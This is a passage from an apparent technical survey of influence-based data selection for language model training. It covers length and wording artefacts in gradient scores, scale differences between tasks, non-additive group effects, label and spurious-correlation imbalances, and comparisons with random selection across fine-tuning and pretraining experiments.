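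Neither reason would protect a developer who keeps only the few hundred highest-scoring examples, or one who rewards a generator for high scores.

The choice of reference answers mattered more than the debiasing. With one outside reference answer per question, the Olmo3 average was 38.66. Replacing it with one correct answer from the model gave 39.35, and using the full set of correct and incorrect answers gave 40.12. On OpenR1, the averages were 57.66, 57.87 and 58.66. When Wang and colleagues gave the incorrect answers a positive weight too, the averages fell to 38.86 and 57.75. They also note that a few malformed examples still score highly after debiasing, so gradient size cannot be the only artefact.

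### Response length

As mentioned earlier, averaging gradients over tokens tends to give short responses larger gradients. Xia and colleagues suggest a simple way to see why. Suppose each token's gradient consists of a part m that the whole response shares, perhaps because of its topic, and independent noise with a typical length of s. Averaging over n tokens leaves the shared part unchanged while the noise partly cancels:

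expected squared length of the average = ‖m‖² + s²/n

If m has length 1 and the noise has length 10, a response of one token has a gradient of length about 10. At 100 tokens the gradient's length is about 1.4, and for very long responses it approaches 1. Xia and colleagues doubt that the noise is independent, because the words of a text depend on each other. However, the gradients and Adam optimiser updates they measured shrank as responses got longer. The survey *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (2026) cites a theoretical analysis in which the gradient's length falls as a power of the sequence length.

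In this simple model, short and long responses have the same score on average, because the noise in the dot product with the reference gradient cancels out across examples. But the scores of short responses vary more, so these responses are overrepresented at both ends of the ranking, and top-k selection takes only the top end. A short response can rank near the top because of one or two particular tokens.

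Xia and colleagues tested how much the cosine helps by selecting 5% of their pool with each kind of score and training Llama-2-7B on each selection. They used three benchmarks: MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects; TyDiQA; and BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. The table gives the benchmark score and, in brackets, the average length of the selected data in tokens.

| Benchmark | Random | Dot product | Cosine |
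|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 46.5 (105) | 47.3 (11) | 50.2 (15) |
| TyDiQA | 52.7 (105) | 52.3 (20) | 56.2 (44) |
| BBH | 38.9 (105) | 37.4 (19) | 41.5 (101) |

With the dot product, the three scores average 45.7, slightly below the 46.0 for random data. The cosine raises the average to 49.3, a gain of 3.6 points, which is five times the gain from the cosine in Wang and colleagues' experiment. One plausible reason is that the dot product filled the whole selection with short responses instead of adding a few bad examples to a large set. Xia and colleagues point out that a model trained only on short responses would not learn to write long ones. For BBH, where answers include several steps of reasoning, the dot product selected data with an average length of only 19 tokens.

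For MMLU, the cosine also chose very short data, but the benchmark score was still 3.7 points higher than with random selection. The correct answer to an MMLU question is a single letter, so short training responses suit the task. Length is an artefact only when it raises an example's estimated influence by more than the task justifies, and forcing every selection to have the same average length would remove useful information.

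According to *Efficient Data Selection at Scale via Influence Distillation* (2025), normalising gradients before comparing them is now common practice, but it may not remove the whole effect of length. *TRIM* (2025) compares selections for GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems. The examples chosen by LESS averaged 323 tokens, while those chosen by TRIM, which scores individual tokens using the model's attention, averaged 446.

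Xia and colleagues do not regard the length effect as a flaw in the influence formula. A short example does have a larger gradient, and a training step on that example alone does move the parameters further. They think selecting individual tokens would be better, because some tokens in a response help and others do not, but they considered this too computationally demanding for large models at the time.

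### Wording and layout

A gradient depends on the exact text of an example, including details that have nothing to do with its content. In *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution*, Gu, Pang and Shen tested how much these details affect data selection. They wrote five versions of each reference set with the same questions and answers but different instructions or labels. One GSM8K version begins "Solve the following math problem" and labels the answer "Answer", while another begins "Solve the math problem below" and labels it "Solution".

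They then used each version to select the top 5% of a pool of about 330,000 examples. If the scores depended only on content, all five selections would be the same. The table shows the average overlap between pairs of selections, which is the number of examples in both divided by the number in at least one. CIGA is the researchers' own method, and HellaSwag is a benchmark in which models choose the most likely continuation of a passage.

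| Reference task | LESS, Llama-2-7B | CIGA, Llama-2-7B | LESS, Qwen3-4B | CIGA, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TyDiQA | 41.4% | 42.4% | 62.8% | 50.0% |
| MMLU | 62.2% | 76.0% | 57.0% | 68.1% |
| BBH | 68.9% | 71.9% | 48.6% | 67.1% |
| GSM8K | 46.1% | 52.0% | 13.3% | 21.6% |
| HellaSwag | 22.6% | 49.3% | 18.5% | 36.6% |
| Average | 48.2% | 58.3% | 40.0% | 48.7% |

An overlap of 48% means two selections share about 65% of their examples. For LESS on GSM8K with Qwen3-4B, the overlap of 13% means they share only about 23%. Two random selections of this size would share 5%, so the content of the reference set still has some effect. But rewording the instruction replaced most of the selected data.

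CIGA tries to reduce this sensitivity by using gradients from a single layer of the model. For each layer, it measures the average size of the updates and how much they vary when the wording changes. It puts both quantities on a common scale across layers and picks the layer with the highest value of

size of updates − 0.7 × variation across wordings

The chosen layers were always near the middle of the network. CIGA ranks the pool by the cosine between gradients in that layer. It also ranks the pool by similarity of meaning, using a separate model that turns texts into vectors, and combines the two rankings:

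combined score = (1 − w) / (60 + gradient rank) + w / (60 + similarity rank)

The weight w is larger for tasks where rewording an example changes its gradient a lot compared with how much gradients differ between examples. Most of the improvement in overlap came from the choice of layer. Without the similarity ranking, the average overlaps were still 56.4% and 47.0%.

Gu, Pang and Shen also trained models on the selected data. Averaged over the five benchmarks, CIGA beat random selection by 2.11 points on Llama-2-7B and 1.04 points on Qwen3-4B, while LESS beat random selection by 0.66 and 0.61 points respectively. CIGA's lead over every other selection method was statistically significant on Llama-2-7B, but its lead over LESS was not significant on Qwen3-4B.

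Much of the gain on Llama-2-7B comes from TyDiQA, where CIGA scored 56.2 and random selection 49.5. The researchers also used TyDiQA to choose the method's settings. On the other four benchmarks, the average gain is 0.98 points on Llama-2-7B and 1.06 on Qwen3-4B. On BBH with Llama-2-7B, CIGA scored 41.4, slightly below random selection's 41.9.

A more stable selection did not always produce a better model. On HellaSwag, CIGA roughly doubled the overlap, yet both models trained on its selections scored within 0.3 points of random selection. On TyDiQA with Qwen3-4B, CIGA's selections were less stable than those of LESS, but the model trained on them scored slightly higher. If many examples in a pool are about equally useful, rewording can replace most of a selection without affecting the result. Low overlap therefore shows that wording affects the influence scores, but only training a model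 can show whether this does harm.

The form of the answer can matter even more than the wording of the instruction. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) rewrote questions from each of five benchmarks in seven answer formats, which fall into three classes: yes-or-no judgments, a choice between four options, and JSON, a structured data format. This gave 35 small datasets. They compared the gradients of every pair using cosine similarity, corrected for the noise within each dataset. They excluded the parameters that represent individual tokens, so that gradients would not look similar just because the answers shared letters or words.

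Two datasets with different questions but the same class of format had a corrected cosine of about 0.4. Two datasets with the same questions in different classes of format had a cosine of about 0, the same as pairs with nothing in common. The pattern held in models from several families, with 1 to 13 billion parameters, and from early pretraining checkpoints onwards.

Kim and colleagues then examined the data that LESS had selected in Xia and colleagues' experiments. Single-letter answers were 3.7 times as common in the selection for MMLU as in the pool, but they still made up only just over 3% of that selection, up from 0.9% of the pool. Step-by-step reasoning was 2.4 times as common in the selection for BBH as in the pool, and short answers were 1.9 times as common in the selection for TyDiQA.

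Xia and colleagues concluded that LESS selects examples by the kind of reasoning a task needs rather than by surface features. Their evidence was that, for a question in Bengali, LESS selected an English example, while simpler methods selected unrelated tasks in Bengali. But the Bengali question and the English example both ask for an answer based on a given passage, so they share a format as well as a skill, and either could explain the selection. Most existing datasets cannot be used to separate the two.

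A preference for the right format is not always an artefact either. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that training on data in a benchmark's format often improves the benchmark score, and they do not dispute the gains that LESS achieved. In that case the estimate may be right, because learning the format does lower the loss on the reference set. But if the developer wanted the model to learn the subject matter, the reference set was the wrong target.

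### Differences in scale between tasks

When scores are much higher on one task than on another, ranking examples by their highest score on any task, as LESS does, can favour ordinary examples over exceptional ones. Suppose that scores on task 1 have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, while scores on task 2 have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. Example P scores 11 on task 1 and 2 on task 2, and example Q scores 9 and 5. P ranks above Q because its highest score is 11 and Q's is 9, even though P is near the average on both tasks and Q is three standard deviations above the mean on task 2.

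Dai and colleagues found this problem when they used LESS to choose data for seven benchmarks at once. They trained Llama-3-8B on examples selected from UltraInteract, a dataset for training models in mathematics, programming and logic. The reference set contained the same number of examples from each benchmark, 50, but UltraInteract still had its highest average influence on MMLU, a test of general knowledge that has less in common with it than the reasoning tasks do. When LESS selected 10% of the dataset, more of the selected examples had their highest influence on MMLU than on any other task. This did not improve the model's MMLU score, which was 64.7, compared with 64.9 for random selection.

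Gradient length cannot explain these differences directly, because LESS uses the cosine. A high average cosine means that a reference example's gradient points in roughly the same direction as the pool's gradients overall. Almost any example in the pool then gets a high score for that reference example, whether or not it is especially useful.

The correction, called BIDS, starts by normalising the scores separately for each reference example:

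normalised score = (score − mean score on this reference example) / standard deviation of those scores

In the example above, P's highest normalised score is 0.5 and Q's is 3, so Q now comes first. BIDS then selects examples one at a time. At each step, it takes the candidate whose score on any one reference example most exceeds the selected data's average score on that example. This favours tasks that the selected data covers poorly.

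Dai and colleagues obtained these scores with 10% of the pool:

| Benchmark | Random | LESS | BIDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 47.8 | 44.7 | 48.2 |
| MBPP (programming) | 50.6 | 51.3 | 50.4 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 65.0 | 62.0 | 65.1 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 64.9 | 64.7 | 64.9 |
| GSM-Plus (mathematics) | 43.9 | 44.6 | 45.1 |
| MATH (mathematics) | 24.0 | 24.3 | 25.1 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 17.8 | 19.3 | 23.4 |
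| Average | 44.9 | 44.4 | 46.0 |

LESS did slightly worse than random selection on average, mainly because of its scores on HumanEval and BBH. BIDS did better than both, but most of its gain came from IFEval, which accounts for about 0.8 of the 1.1 points by which it beat random selection. Averaged over the other benchmarks, the gain over random is 0.4 points. IFEval results also vary a lot between runs, which is why Dai and colleagues used the median of three evaluations for it.

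BIDS also had the highest average at other budgets and on another model. With 5% of the pool, the averages for random selection, LESS and BIDS were 43.4, 43.9 and 44.6, and with 15% they were 45.7, 45.2 and 46.1. On Mistral-7B with a 10% budget, they were 41.0, 41.4 and 42.5.

Dai and colleagues also tested the two parts of BIDS separately. Selecting examples by their highest unnormalised score on any single reference example gave an average of 45.0 on Llama-3-8B with 10% of the pool. Normalising the scores raised this to 45.6, and also selecting examples one at a time raised it to 46.0. More than half of the improvement came from normalising, which puts the scores on a common scale.

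Normalising does not change the order of the pool for any single reference example, so it cannot correct an estimate that ranks examples wrongly for a task. It only changes how the developer compares tasks. It can also hide real differences between them, because if a pool contains excellent data for mathematics and nothing of value for programming, the best programming examples will still get high normalised scores. Normalisation therefore suits a developer who wants balanced improvement more than one who wants the largest total improvement.

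The cause of the scale differences is still unclear. Across six of the seven benchmarks, Dai and colleagues found that tasks with shorter reference answers had higher average influence (correlation −0.77). MMLU had both the shortest answers and the highest influence. But six tasks is a small sample, IFEval did not fit the pattern, and the correlation across individual reference examples was only −0.08. The researchers suggest that averaging over tokens might affect a gradient's direction as well as its length, and cosine similarity would correct only for the length.

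Similar imbalances occur in scores that don't use gradients. Scores based on the similarity of the model's internal activations favoured programming data. When Dai and colleagues applied BIDS to these scores and selected 5% of the pool, the average rose from 41.8 to 44.8, compared with 43.4 for random selection.

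## How individually high-scoring examples make a poor training set

Most of the corrections described so far change how single examples rank. Apart from BIDS, they don't account for what the model would already learn from the other selected examples. An example's usefulness depends on the rest of the training set, so a developer can have perfectly accurate individual scores and still select a poor set.

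### Two duplicates and a complementary example

Suppose the reference-set loss depends on two parameters, x and y:

reference-set loss = (x − 1)² + (y − 1)²

The model starts at x = 0 and y = 0, where the loss is 2. Each training example shifts the parameters by a fixed amount, and the shifts add up. Example A raises x by 0.6, and A′ is an exact copy of A. Example C raises y by 0.5.

| Training data | Parameters afterwards | Loss | Fall in loss | Sum of the separate falls |
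|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (or A′) | (0.6, 0) | 1.16 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| C | (0, 0.5) | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| A and A′ | (1.2, 0) | 1.04 | 0.96 | 1.68 |
| A and C | (0.6, 0.5) | 0.41 | 1.59 | 1.59 |

A developer who picks two examples by ranking their separate effects chooses A and its copy, A′. Adding A′ increases the fall from A alone by only 0.12, while adding C would have increased it by 0.75. The separate effects in the table are exact, so a better estimate would not change the choice. Ranking by gradient similarity also selects A and A′, and it predicts a fall of 2.4 when the actual fall is 0.96.

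Interactions can also make an example more useful than it looks. Suppose example D raises x by 1 and lowers y by 0.5. On its own it raises the loss by 0.25, so top-k selection would reject it. After training on C, however, adding D lowers the loss by a further 0.25, because C compensates for the drop in y.

A duplicate can have a very small retraining effect because the other copy remains. When a model is trained on A, its copy A′ and C, removing either copy raises the loss by 0.12, but removing both raises it by 0.96, four times the sum of the two separate removals. A developer who deleted every example with a small retraining effect would therefore lose everything the model learned from the copies.

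*Most Influential Subset Selection* (2024) calls this amplification and shows that in linear regression the ratio of the joint effect to the sum can grow without limit. It also describes cancellation, in which removing a whole group has less effect than removing part of it. In one example, removing the two data points with the largest separate effects has less effect than removing just one of them.

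A natural remedy is greedy selection, which chooses one example, scores the others again given that choice, and repeats. In the table this gives A and then C, the best pair. But it can also fail. Suppose E raises both parameters by 0.7, F raises x by 1, and G raises y by 1. E lowers the loss the most on its own, by 1.82, so greedy selection takes it first. Adding F or G then overshoots, which reduces the total fall to 1.42. F and G together would have brought the loss to zero. *Finding Most Influential Sets* (2026) explains that greedy selection never drops an earlier choice, so it cannot find a best set of the required size if that choice belongs to none of them.

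### Correcting scores for overlap

Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add the missing interactions to the influence function. For a set of examples that a developer might add, their estimate amounts to

predicted fall in loss = Σᵢ sᵢ − ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ uᵢᵀ K uⱼ

Here sᵢ is the ordinary influence score of example i, uᵢ is the parameter shift it causes, and K is the Hessian of the reference-set loss. The second sum runs over all pairs, including each example paired with itself. Where the loss curves upwards, two examples that shift the parameters in similar directions have a large positive product, which lowers the prediction.

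In the example above, K equals 2 along each parameter and has no cross terms. For A and A′, the ordinary scores sum to 2.4. Each of the four products is 0.6 × 2 × 0.6 = 0.72, so the correction is half their sum, 1.44, and the prediction is 2.4 − 1.44 = 0.96, the true value. The match is exact because the loss is quadratic and the shifts are additive, neither of which holds exactly for a neural network.

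Heo and colleagues tested such predictions by retraining without groups of examples. In all six combinations of dataset and model, the corrected estimate ranked the groups more accurately than the ordinary sum. They also used the corrected estimate to greedily select instruction data for Llama-3.1-8B, where it beat earlier methods based on influence or similarity on five of seven tasks. Ordinary influence-based selection did worse than random selection in the same experiment.

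A simpler approach is to subtract a penalty for similarity. Zhao, Kawanishi and colleagues (2026), in *Query-based Submodular Data Selection for Efficient Instruction Tuning*, choose examples one at a time by

relevance to the reference set − 2λ × total similarity to the examples already chosen

Both quantities come from gradient cosines, and the developer sets λ by hand. The method selected only 0.5% of a pool of 270,000 examples, or 1,350, and outperformed LESS on MMLU, TyDiQA and BBH. Its advantage grew as the budget shrank, which is consistent with duplicates doing more harm when fewer examples are selected. The method also generates new examples for directions that the selection covers poorly, but most of the improvement came from the selection rule.

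Penalising redundancy can also hurt performance on the target tasks. *DAiSy* (2026), a method for choosing pretraining data, gives near-duplicates almost equal scores, so it can select both. In one test on a model with 124 million parameters, the researchers penalised documents that the model had already trained on. The share of documents used rose from 43% to 79%, and the loss on general web text fell from 3.081 to 2.934. But the loss on downstream tasks rose slightly, from 3.325 to 3.352. Repeating a useful document can be better than replacing it with a new but less relevant one.

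### The GSM8K and Dolly experiment

In one example of a narrow selection, a model did worse on school mathematics after training only on school mathematics. Su, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Refreshing LESS, Selecting Better*, built pools of 5,000 training problems from GSM8K and 5,000 examples from Dolly, a dataset of general instructions and answers. They scored each pool with LESS-style gradients from Qwen3-4B-Base, using 100 GSM8K problems as the reference set, and trained the same model on 1,000 selected examples.

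Top-k selection took 1,000 GSM8K examples and no Dolly examples from each of the three sampled pools. The selected prompts were also similar in length, mostly between about 30 and 66 words.

Su and colleagues then applied quotas to the same scores. They divided each source into four equal-sized groups by prompt length and selected the 125 highest-scoring examples from each group, giving 500 per source. Another version needed less computation because it recomputed gradients for only 30% of the pool and reused older ones for the rest. The table shows percentage accuracy on the full GSM8K test.

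| Selection | Pool 1 | Pool 2 | Pool 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 19.6 | 23.7 | 35.6 | 26.3 |
| Random | 52.9 | 28.2 | 35.5 | 38.9 |
| Random, with the prompt lengths of top-k | 35.6 | 43.4 | 18.0 | 32.3 |
| Quotas, all gradients recomputed | 66.1 | 45.3 | 54.4 | 55.3 |
| Quotas, 30% of gradients recomputed | 61.6 | 47.7 | 43.8 | 51.0 |

On average, top-k selection scored about 13 points below random selection. The less compute-intensive quota method scored 12 points above random selection, and the full version scored 16 points above. On ASDiv, a separate set of arithmetic word problems, top-k selection again scored lowest, at 16.3% compared with 24.8% for random selection.

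The gain from quotas is more reliable than the loss from top-k selection. Both quota methods beat random selection on all three pools. Almost all of top-k's 13-point drop came from the first pool, and on the third it equalled random selection. Training on the same selection with a different random seed changed accuracy by up to 8.9 points, with a standard deviation of about 4.

The row with matched lengths was meant to separate the effect of length from that of source. It averages 6.6 points below ordinary random selection, and Su and colleagues conclude that the narrow range of lengths caused part of the drop and the missing source caused the rest. This control is weak because it changed both factors at once. GSM8K prompts are more common at the chosen lengths, so matching the lengths also raised the number of GSM8K examples from about 500 to 772 in the first pool and 844 in the second.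 On the second pool, the control beat ordinary random selection by 15 points.

A clearer test applied the quotas separately to the first pool. Each result below comes from one training run and 200 test questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

| Rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Top-k | 22.0% |
| Length quotas only | 10.0% |
| Source quotas only | 41.0% |
| Both, half GSM8K | 65.5% |
| Both, 70% GSM8K | 40.0% |
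| Both, 80% GSM8K | 35.0% |

With length quotas alone, the selection still consisted of 1,000 GSM8K examples and did even worse than top-k. Source quotas nearly doubled accuracy, and adding length quotas brought another large gain. The missing source seems to have been the main problem in this pool, and variety in length helped only when both sources were present.

The results also suggest that the influence scores contained useful information. The pool was half GSM8K and half Dolly, and the length groups were equally large, so random selection gives the same mix of sources and lengths on average as selection with quotas. The two methods differ only in that the quota method takes the highest-scoring examples in each group. The scores apparently ranked similar examples well but were a poor guide to how much of each kind to include.

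It is still unclear why general instructions improved a mathematics score. Su and colleagues note that all their accuracies are below published results for the base model, partly because of the chat format used in training and strict answer matching. The differences may therefore partly reflect how well each model kept its existing abilities or learned the required answer format. The researchers compared accuracies, not reference-set losses, so the experiment does not show whether the examples' individual effects failed to add up or the reference-set loss was a poor target.

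The quotas also depended on choices that may not suit another pool. An equal split was best here, but the researchers had built the pool that way. When they grouped examples by gradient instead of by source label, quotas proportional to group size gave 57.9% on the first pool, compared with 52.9% for random selection and 35.0% for equal quotas.

The gain also did not carry over to another model. Mistral-7B reached 42.7% after training on the random selection from the first pool and 39.7% after training on the full quota selection, which used Qwen's gradients. This was a single comparison, but it differs from Xia and colleagues' finding that LESS selections can transfer between model families.

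### Groups with equal average scores

Jiao and Xiong (2026), in *Effective Synthetic Data Curation Requires Group-Level Signals*, tested non-additivity more directly by comparing groups of examples with almost the same average individual effect. They measured an individual effect by training a model on one example for a single step and recording the change in reference-set loss, and a group effect by taking one step on the whole group. Both are actual changes in loss, but over one step rather than a full training run.

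They divided synthetic data (text written by language models) into 20 clusters by meaning. Each group drew its examples from 1 to 20 clusters, with low- and high-scoring examples balanced so that the group's average score matched a target value. The average scores were nearly identical across groups, but the group effects covered a much wider range.

The researchers then trained one model on groups chosen at random, one on groups chosen by average individual effect, and one on groups chosen by group effect. In the pretraining experiment, the model had 400 million parameters and each group contained 5,120 text sequences. On three tests in which the model writes its own answer, selection by group effect improved the average score by 16.9% relative to the starting model, compared with 6.3% for selection by individual effects and 4.7% for random selection. On multiple-choice tests, all three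 methods improved scores by between 3.8% and 4.8%.

Most of the advantage in free-form answers came from SQuAD, a test that asks questions about a passage. The SQuAD score rose from 7.5 to 16.2 with group effects and to 10.3 with individual effects. Without SQuAD, the three gains shrink to 5.4%, 2.8% and 1.9%. Their order stays the same, but the differences between them are much smaller.

The second experiment trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, then tested it on programming, mathematics, reasoning and following instructions. The table gives the average scores from both experiments.

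| Experiment | Examples per group | Starting model | Random | Individual effects | Group effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5,120 | 29.7 | 30.9 | 31.2 | 32.0 |
| Pretraining | 10,240 | 29.7 | 30.8 | 30.5 | 31.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 128 | 32.9 | 34.2 | 33.5 | 35.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 512 | 32.9 | 34.0 | 34.2 | 35.2 |

Group effects gave the best average in every row. With the larger pretraining groups, however, they beat random selection by only 0.2 points, and the advantage on SQuAD disappeared. Jiao and Xiong trained one model per selection, so chance could explain a difference that small. The design also deliberately put individual effects at a disadvantage. All the groups had nearly the same average individual effect, so selecting by that average was close to selecting at random. The experiment shows that group effects contain extra information, but not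 how often individual scores would mislead a developer selecting from an ordinary pool.

Another experiment compared two selection rules that start from the same gradients. GradSim ranks examples by gradient similarity to the reference set. GREATS, a greedy method, also subtracts a penalty when an example's gradient points in the same direction as those already selected. The pools contained 1, 10 or 50 paraphrases of each web document.

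| Paraphrases per document | Random | GradSim | GREATS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.4 | 28.9 | 31.9 |
| 10 | 29.6 | 28.0 | 30.3 |
| 50 | 28.1 | 27.0 | 27.9 |

GREATS beat GradSim in every pool, as expected if the penalty removes redundant examples. Its lead over random selection is less secure, because it disappears at 50 paraphrases, where redundancy should matter most, and comes entirely from SQuAD at 1 and 10. On the other seven tests, GREATS averaged 33.0 and 32.2 in those two pools, below random selection's 33.3 and 32.9.

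Measuring a group effect takes more computation than adding up individual scores, so Jiao and Xiong looked for a way to identify the groups where it matters most. They use gradient diversity, the average squared distance between the examples' gradients and the group's mean gradient. If training uses plain gradient steps of size η, then

|average individual effect − group effect| ≤ ½ β η² × gradient diversity

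where β is an upper limit on how sharply the reference-set loss curves.

The first example in this section shows why diversity widens the gap. A single step on A and C together averages their shifts, so x rises by 0.3 and y by 0.25. This lowers the loss by 0.95, while separate steps on A and C lower it by an average of only 0.80. A step on A and A′ gives the same shift as A alone, so the group effect equals the average and the gap is zero. On this measure, individual scores are therefore accurate for duplicates but underestimate the diverse groups that could have taken their place.

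Gradient diversity had a rank correlation of 0.58 to 0.63 with the size of the gap. Jiao and Xiong measured group effects only for the most diverse 20% of groups and used gradient similarity for the rest. They found 75% of the groups in the true top tenth this way, compared with 20% when they chose the groups to measure at random. They still found 69% when they computed gradients for only a tenth of the examples in each group. These tests used the groups with matched averages, where differences in diversity matter more than they would in an ordinary pool.

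### Labels and spurious correlations

When one kind of example dominates both the pool and the reference set, selection can make the imbalance worse. Du, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Roles of Representation and Selection in Data Pruning*, used LESS to choose data for a hate-speech classifier. Only 10% of the texts in their dataset were hateful, and the share was even lower in LESS's selections, which contained very few hateful texts until they covered 90% of the dataset.

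This happens because the gradient of a classifier's final layer depends on the label. If two texts have similar internal representations but opposite labels, their gradients point in roughly opposite directions. Suppose a reference set has nine harmless texts and one hateful one, and all the gradients have length 1 and differ only in sign, which the label determines. A harmless training text scores 1 against each harmless reference text and −1 against the hateful one, for a total of 8. A hateful training text scores −8. Top-k selection therefore picks every harmless text before any hateful one, although a classifier trained only on harmless texts would never learn to recognise hate speech.

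Heo and colleagues calculate the interactions between examples, which these scores leave out. In logistic regression, two similar examples with the same label are partly redundant. Two similar examples with different labels help more together than their separate scores suggest, because the pair indicates where the boundary should be. A hateful text is therefore more useful in a set full of harmless ones than its individual score indicates.

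Du and colleagues corrected the imbalance by making each selection keep the original ratio of labels. LESS performed well on the highly imbalanced data only with this constraint. But the constraint can hurt methods that favour difficult examples, because these methods would otherwise select more of the rare hateful texts.

Label quotas cannot correct an imbalance that nobody has labelled. A spurious correlation is a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in general. In Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs, 95% of the waterbirds appear against water and 95% of the landbirds against land, so a classifier can learn to recognise the background instead of the bird.

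Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, studied ten datasets of this kind. A coreset is a small subset meant to replace the full dataset in training. They selected coresets with five scores, none of which is an influence score:

- EL2N measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the correct label.
- Uncertainty measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible labels.
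- Forgetting counts how often the model learns an example and then gets it wrong again.
- SelfSup is the distance to the nearest cluster of similar examples.
- SupProto is the distance to the centre of the example's own class.

The first three depend on how a model learns the data, and they changed the strength of the spurious correlation more than the two distances did. The examples that EL2N ranked easiest mostly followed the correlation, while the hardest more often broke it. When Dharmasiri and colleagues kept 40% of Waterbirds, the classifier's accuracy on its worst combination of bird and background was 74.6% with the hardest examples, 58.2% with random ones and 30.2% with the easiest. Average accuracy stayed between 95% and 98%, so checking only the average would have missed the problem.

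Choosing hard examples was not a reliable solution. On a dataset of celebrity photographs, it gave a worst-group accuracy of 38.3%, compared with 58.9% for random selection. In very small coresets, the hardest examples often produced poor classifiers even though they weakened the correlation. On two datasets, the researchers also fixed the number of examples from each combination and varied only their difficulty. At small sizes, the hardest examples did no better than random ones, and sometimes did worse, so a balanced mix doesn't guarantee a good training set.

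Influence scores could strengthen a spurious correlation just as they strengthen a label imbalance. If nearly all the waterbirds in the reference set appear against water, training images that share this pattern are likely to score highly. A reference set without the pattern could weaken the correlation. Du and colleagues found some support for this when they trained on one hate-speech dataset and took the reference and test examples from another. LESS outperformed the other selection methods because its reference set matched the test set.

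## Whether influence-based selection beats random selection

Influence-based selection often produces a better model than random selection, but the gain is usually a few points at most, and some experiments found a loss. The right comparison is with the random baseline, a model trained on the same number of examples drawn at random from the same pool. Comparing with a model trained on the whole pool can mislead, because a model trained on a random subset sometimes beats it too.

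Results also depend on what the data are for. They are most favourable in targeted fine-tuning, where a developer selects data for a single task. Broad instruction tuning is harder because one dataset has to serve many tasks. Researchers have found gains in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text, but these depend on how the scores are used to select data.

### LESS on targeted fine-tuning

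The main early result came from Xia and colleagues in 2024. They kept 5% of a pool of about 270,000 examples and repeated each experiment with three random seeds. On Llama-2-7B, LESS averaged 49.3 over three benchmarks, compared with 46.0 for random selection. The table shows the results for two stronger models.

| Training data | Llama-2-13B, MMLU | Llama-2-13B, TyDiQA | Llama-2-13B, BBH | Mistral-7B, MMLU | Mistral-7B, TyDiQA | Mistral-7B, BBH |
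|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 5% | 53.4 | 53.0 | 47.0 | 60.0 | 56.9 | 54.5 |
| LESS, the model's own scores | 54.0 | 54.6 | 50.6 | 61.8 | 60.3 | 56.0 |
| LESS, scores from Llama-2-7B | 54.6 | 57.5 | 49.9 | 60.6 | 61.7 | 56.0 |
| Whole pool | 54.5 | 54.3 | 50.8 | 60.4 | 57.7 | 53.0 |

With each model's own influence scores, LESS beat random selection by an average of 1.9 points on Llama-2-13B and 2.2 points on Mistral-7B. Across all three models, the nine individual gains ranged from 0.6 to 3.7 points. LESS also beat training on the whole pool in five of the nine cases, but on BBH with Mistral-7B, training on a random 5% did too.

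On average, data selected using Llama-2-7B's scores worked at least as well for the other two models as data selected using their own scores. If LESS worked by accurately predicting each example's effect on the target model, the model's own scores should have given better results. The scores may instead be useful because they reflect something that models share, such as how closely an example matches the task in skill or format. The evidence for this is limited, because the TyDiQA results for Mistral-7B varied by about 2 points between seeds.

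The gain also depends on the warm-up run. When Xia and colleagues took plain gradients from the base Llama-2-7B without any warm-up, the average was 46.2, almost the same as for random selection. Using one checkpoint from the usual warm-up raised the average to 47.8, and using four raised it to 49.3. Warming up on the whole pool instead of 5% of it raised the average to 50.5.

Later comparisons found smaller or less regular gains. In *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution*, LESS beat random selection by only about 0.6 points on each of two models. *LESSER* (2026) tests a version that uses gradients from the output layer alone. Across four models, it frequently beat random selection and was competitive with LESS, but a method based on internal activations was also competitive on several benchmarks. In 19 of 20 combinations of model and task, examples with higher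 scores tended to lower the reference-set loss more, even where the benchmark gain was small or absent.

### Pretraining

*DsDm* (2024) applied influence-based selection to pretraining. It models how a learning algorithm uses its training data to make predictions on target tasks, then selects the data with the best predicted performance. This reliably improved performance on the target tasks. It could also greatly improve performance on tasks outside the target set if the targets resembled the tasks expected in deployment.

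*MATES* (2024) reselects data during training because an example's usefulness changes as training proceeds. It starts with a random selection. At regular intervals, it measures the influence of some held-out examples on the current model, trains a second model to predict those measurements, and uses the predictions to score the whole pool. The main model then trains on a new selection until the next update.

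MATES also adds random noise to the scores before ranking them, a procedure called Gumbel top-k. For the first pick, the odds of taking an example with score a over one with score b are

exp((a − b) / τ)

where the temperature τ sets the amount of randomness. If the scores differ by 2, a temperature of 1 makes the better example 7.4 times as likely, while a temperature of 10 makes it only 1.2 times as likely. A temperature near zero gives ordinary top-k selection, and a very high one gives nearly random selection.

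*DATE-LM* used Gumbel top-k to compare attribution methods on pretraining data, with LAMBADA, a test in which models predict the last word of a passage, as the reference set. Every method beat random selection at its best temperature, but some did worse at very high or very low temperatures. Choosing the best temperature from the results favours the attribution methods, because random selection has no setting to tune.

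*An Empirical Study on Influence-Based Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) tested the approach on models that write code. Data selected for its effect on a validation loss helped on downstream programming tasks. The researchers then compared five checkpoints of a model with about a billion parameters, taken between 20 billion and 100 billion tokens of training. The data that helped differed between tasks and between checkpoints, though it changed less late in training. Tasks with similar content tended to benefit from the same data, but tasks that shared only a programming language often did not. A selection made once, for one task, may therefore be a poor choice for another task or a later stage of training.

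### Metagradients

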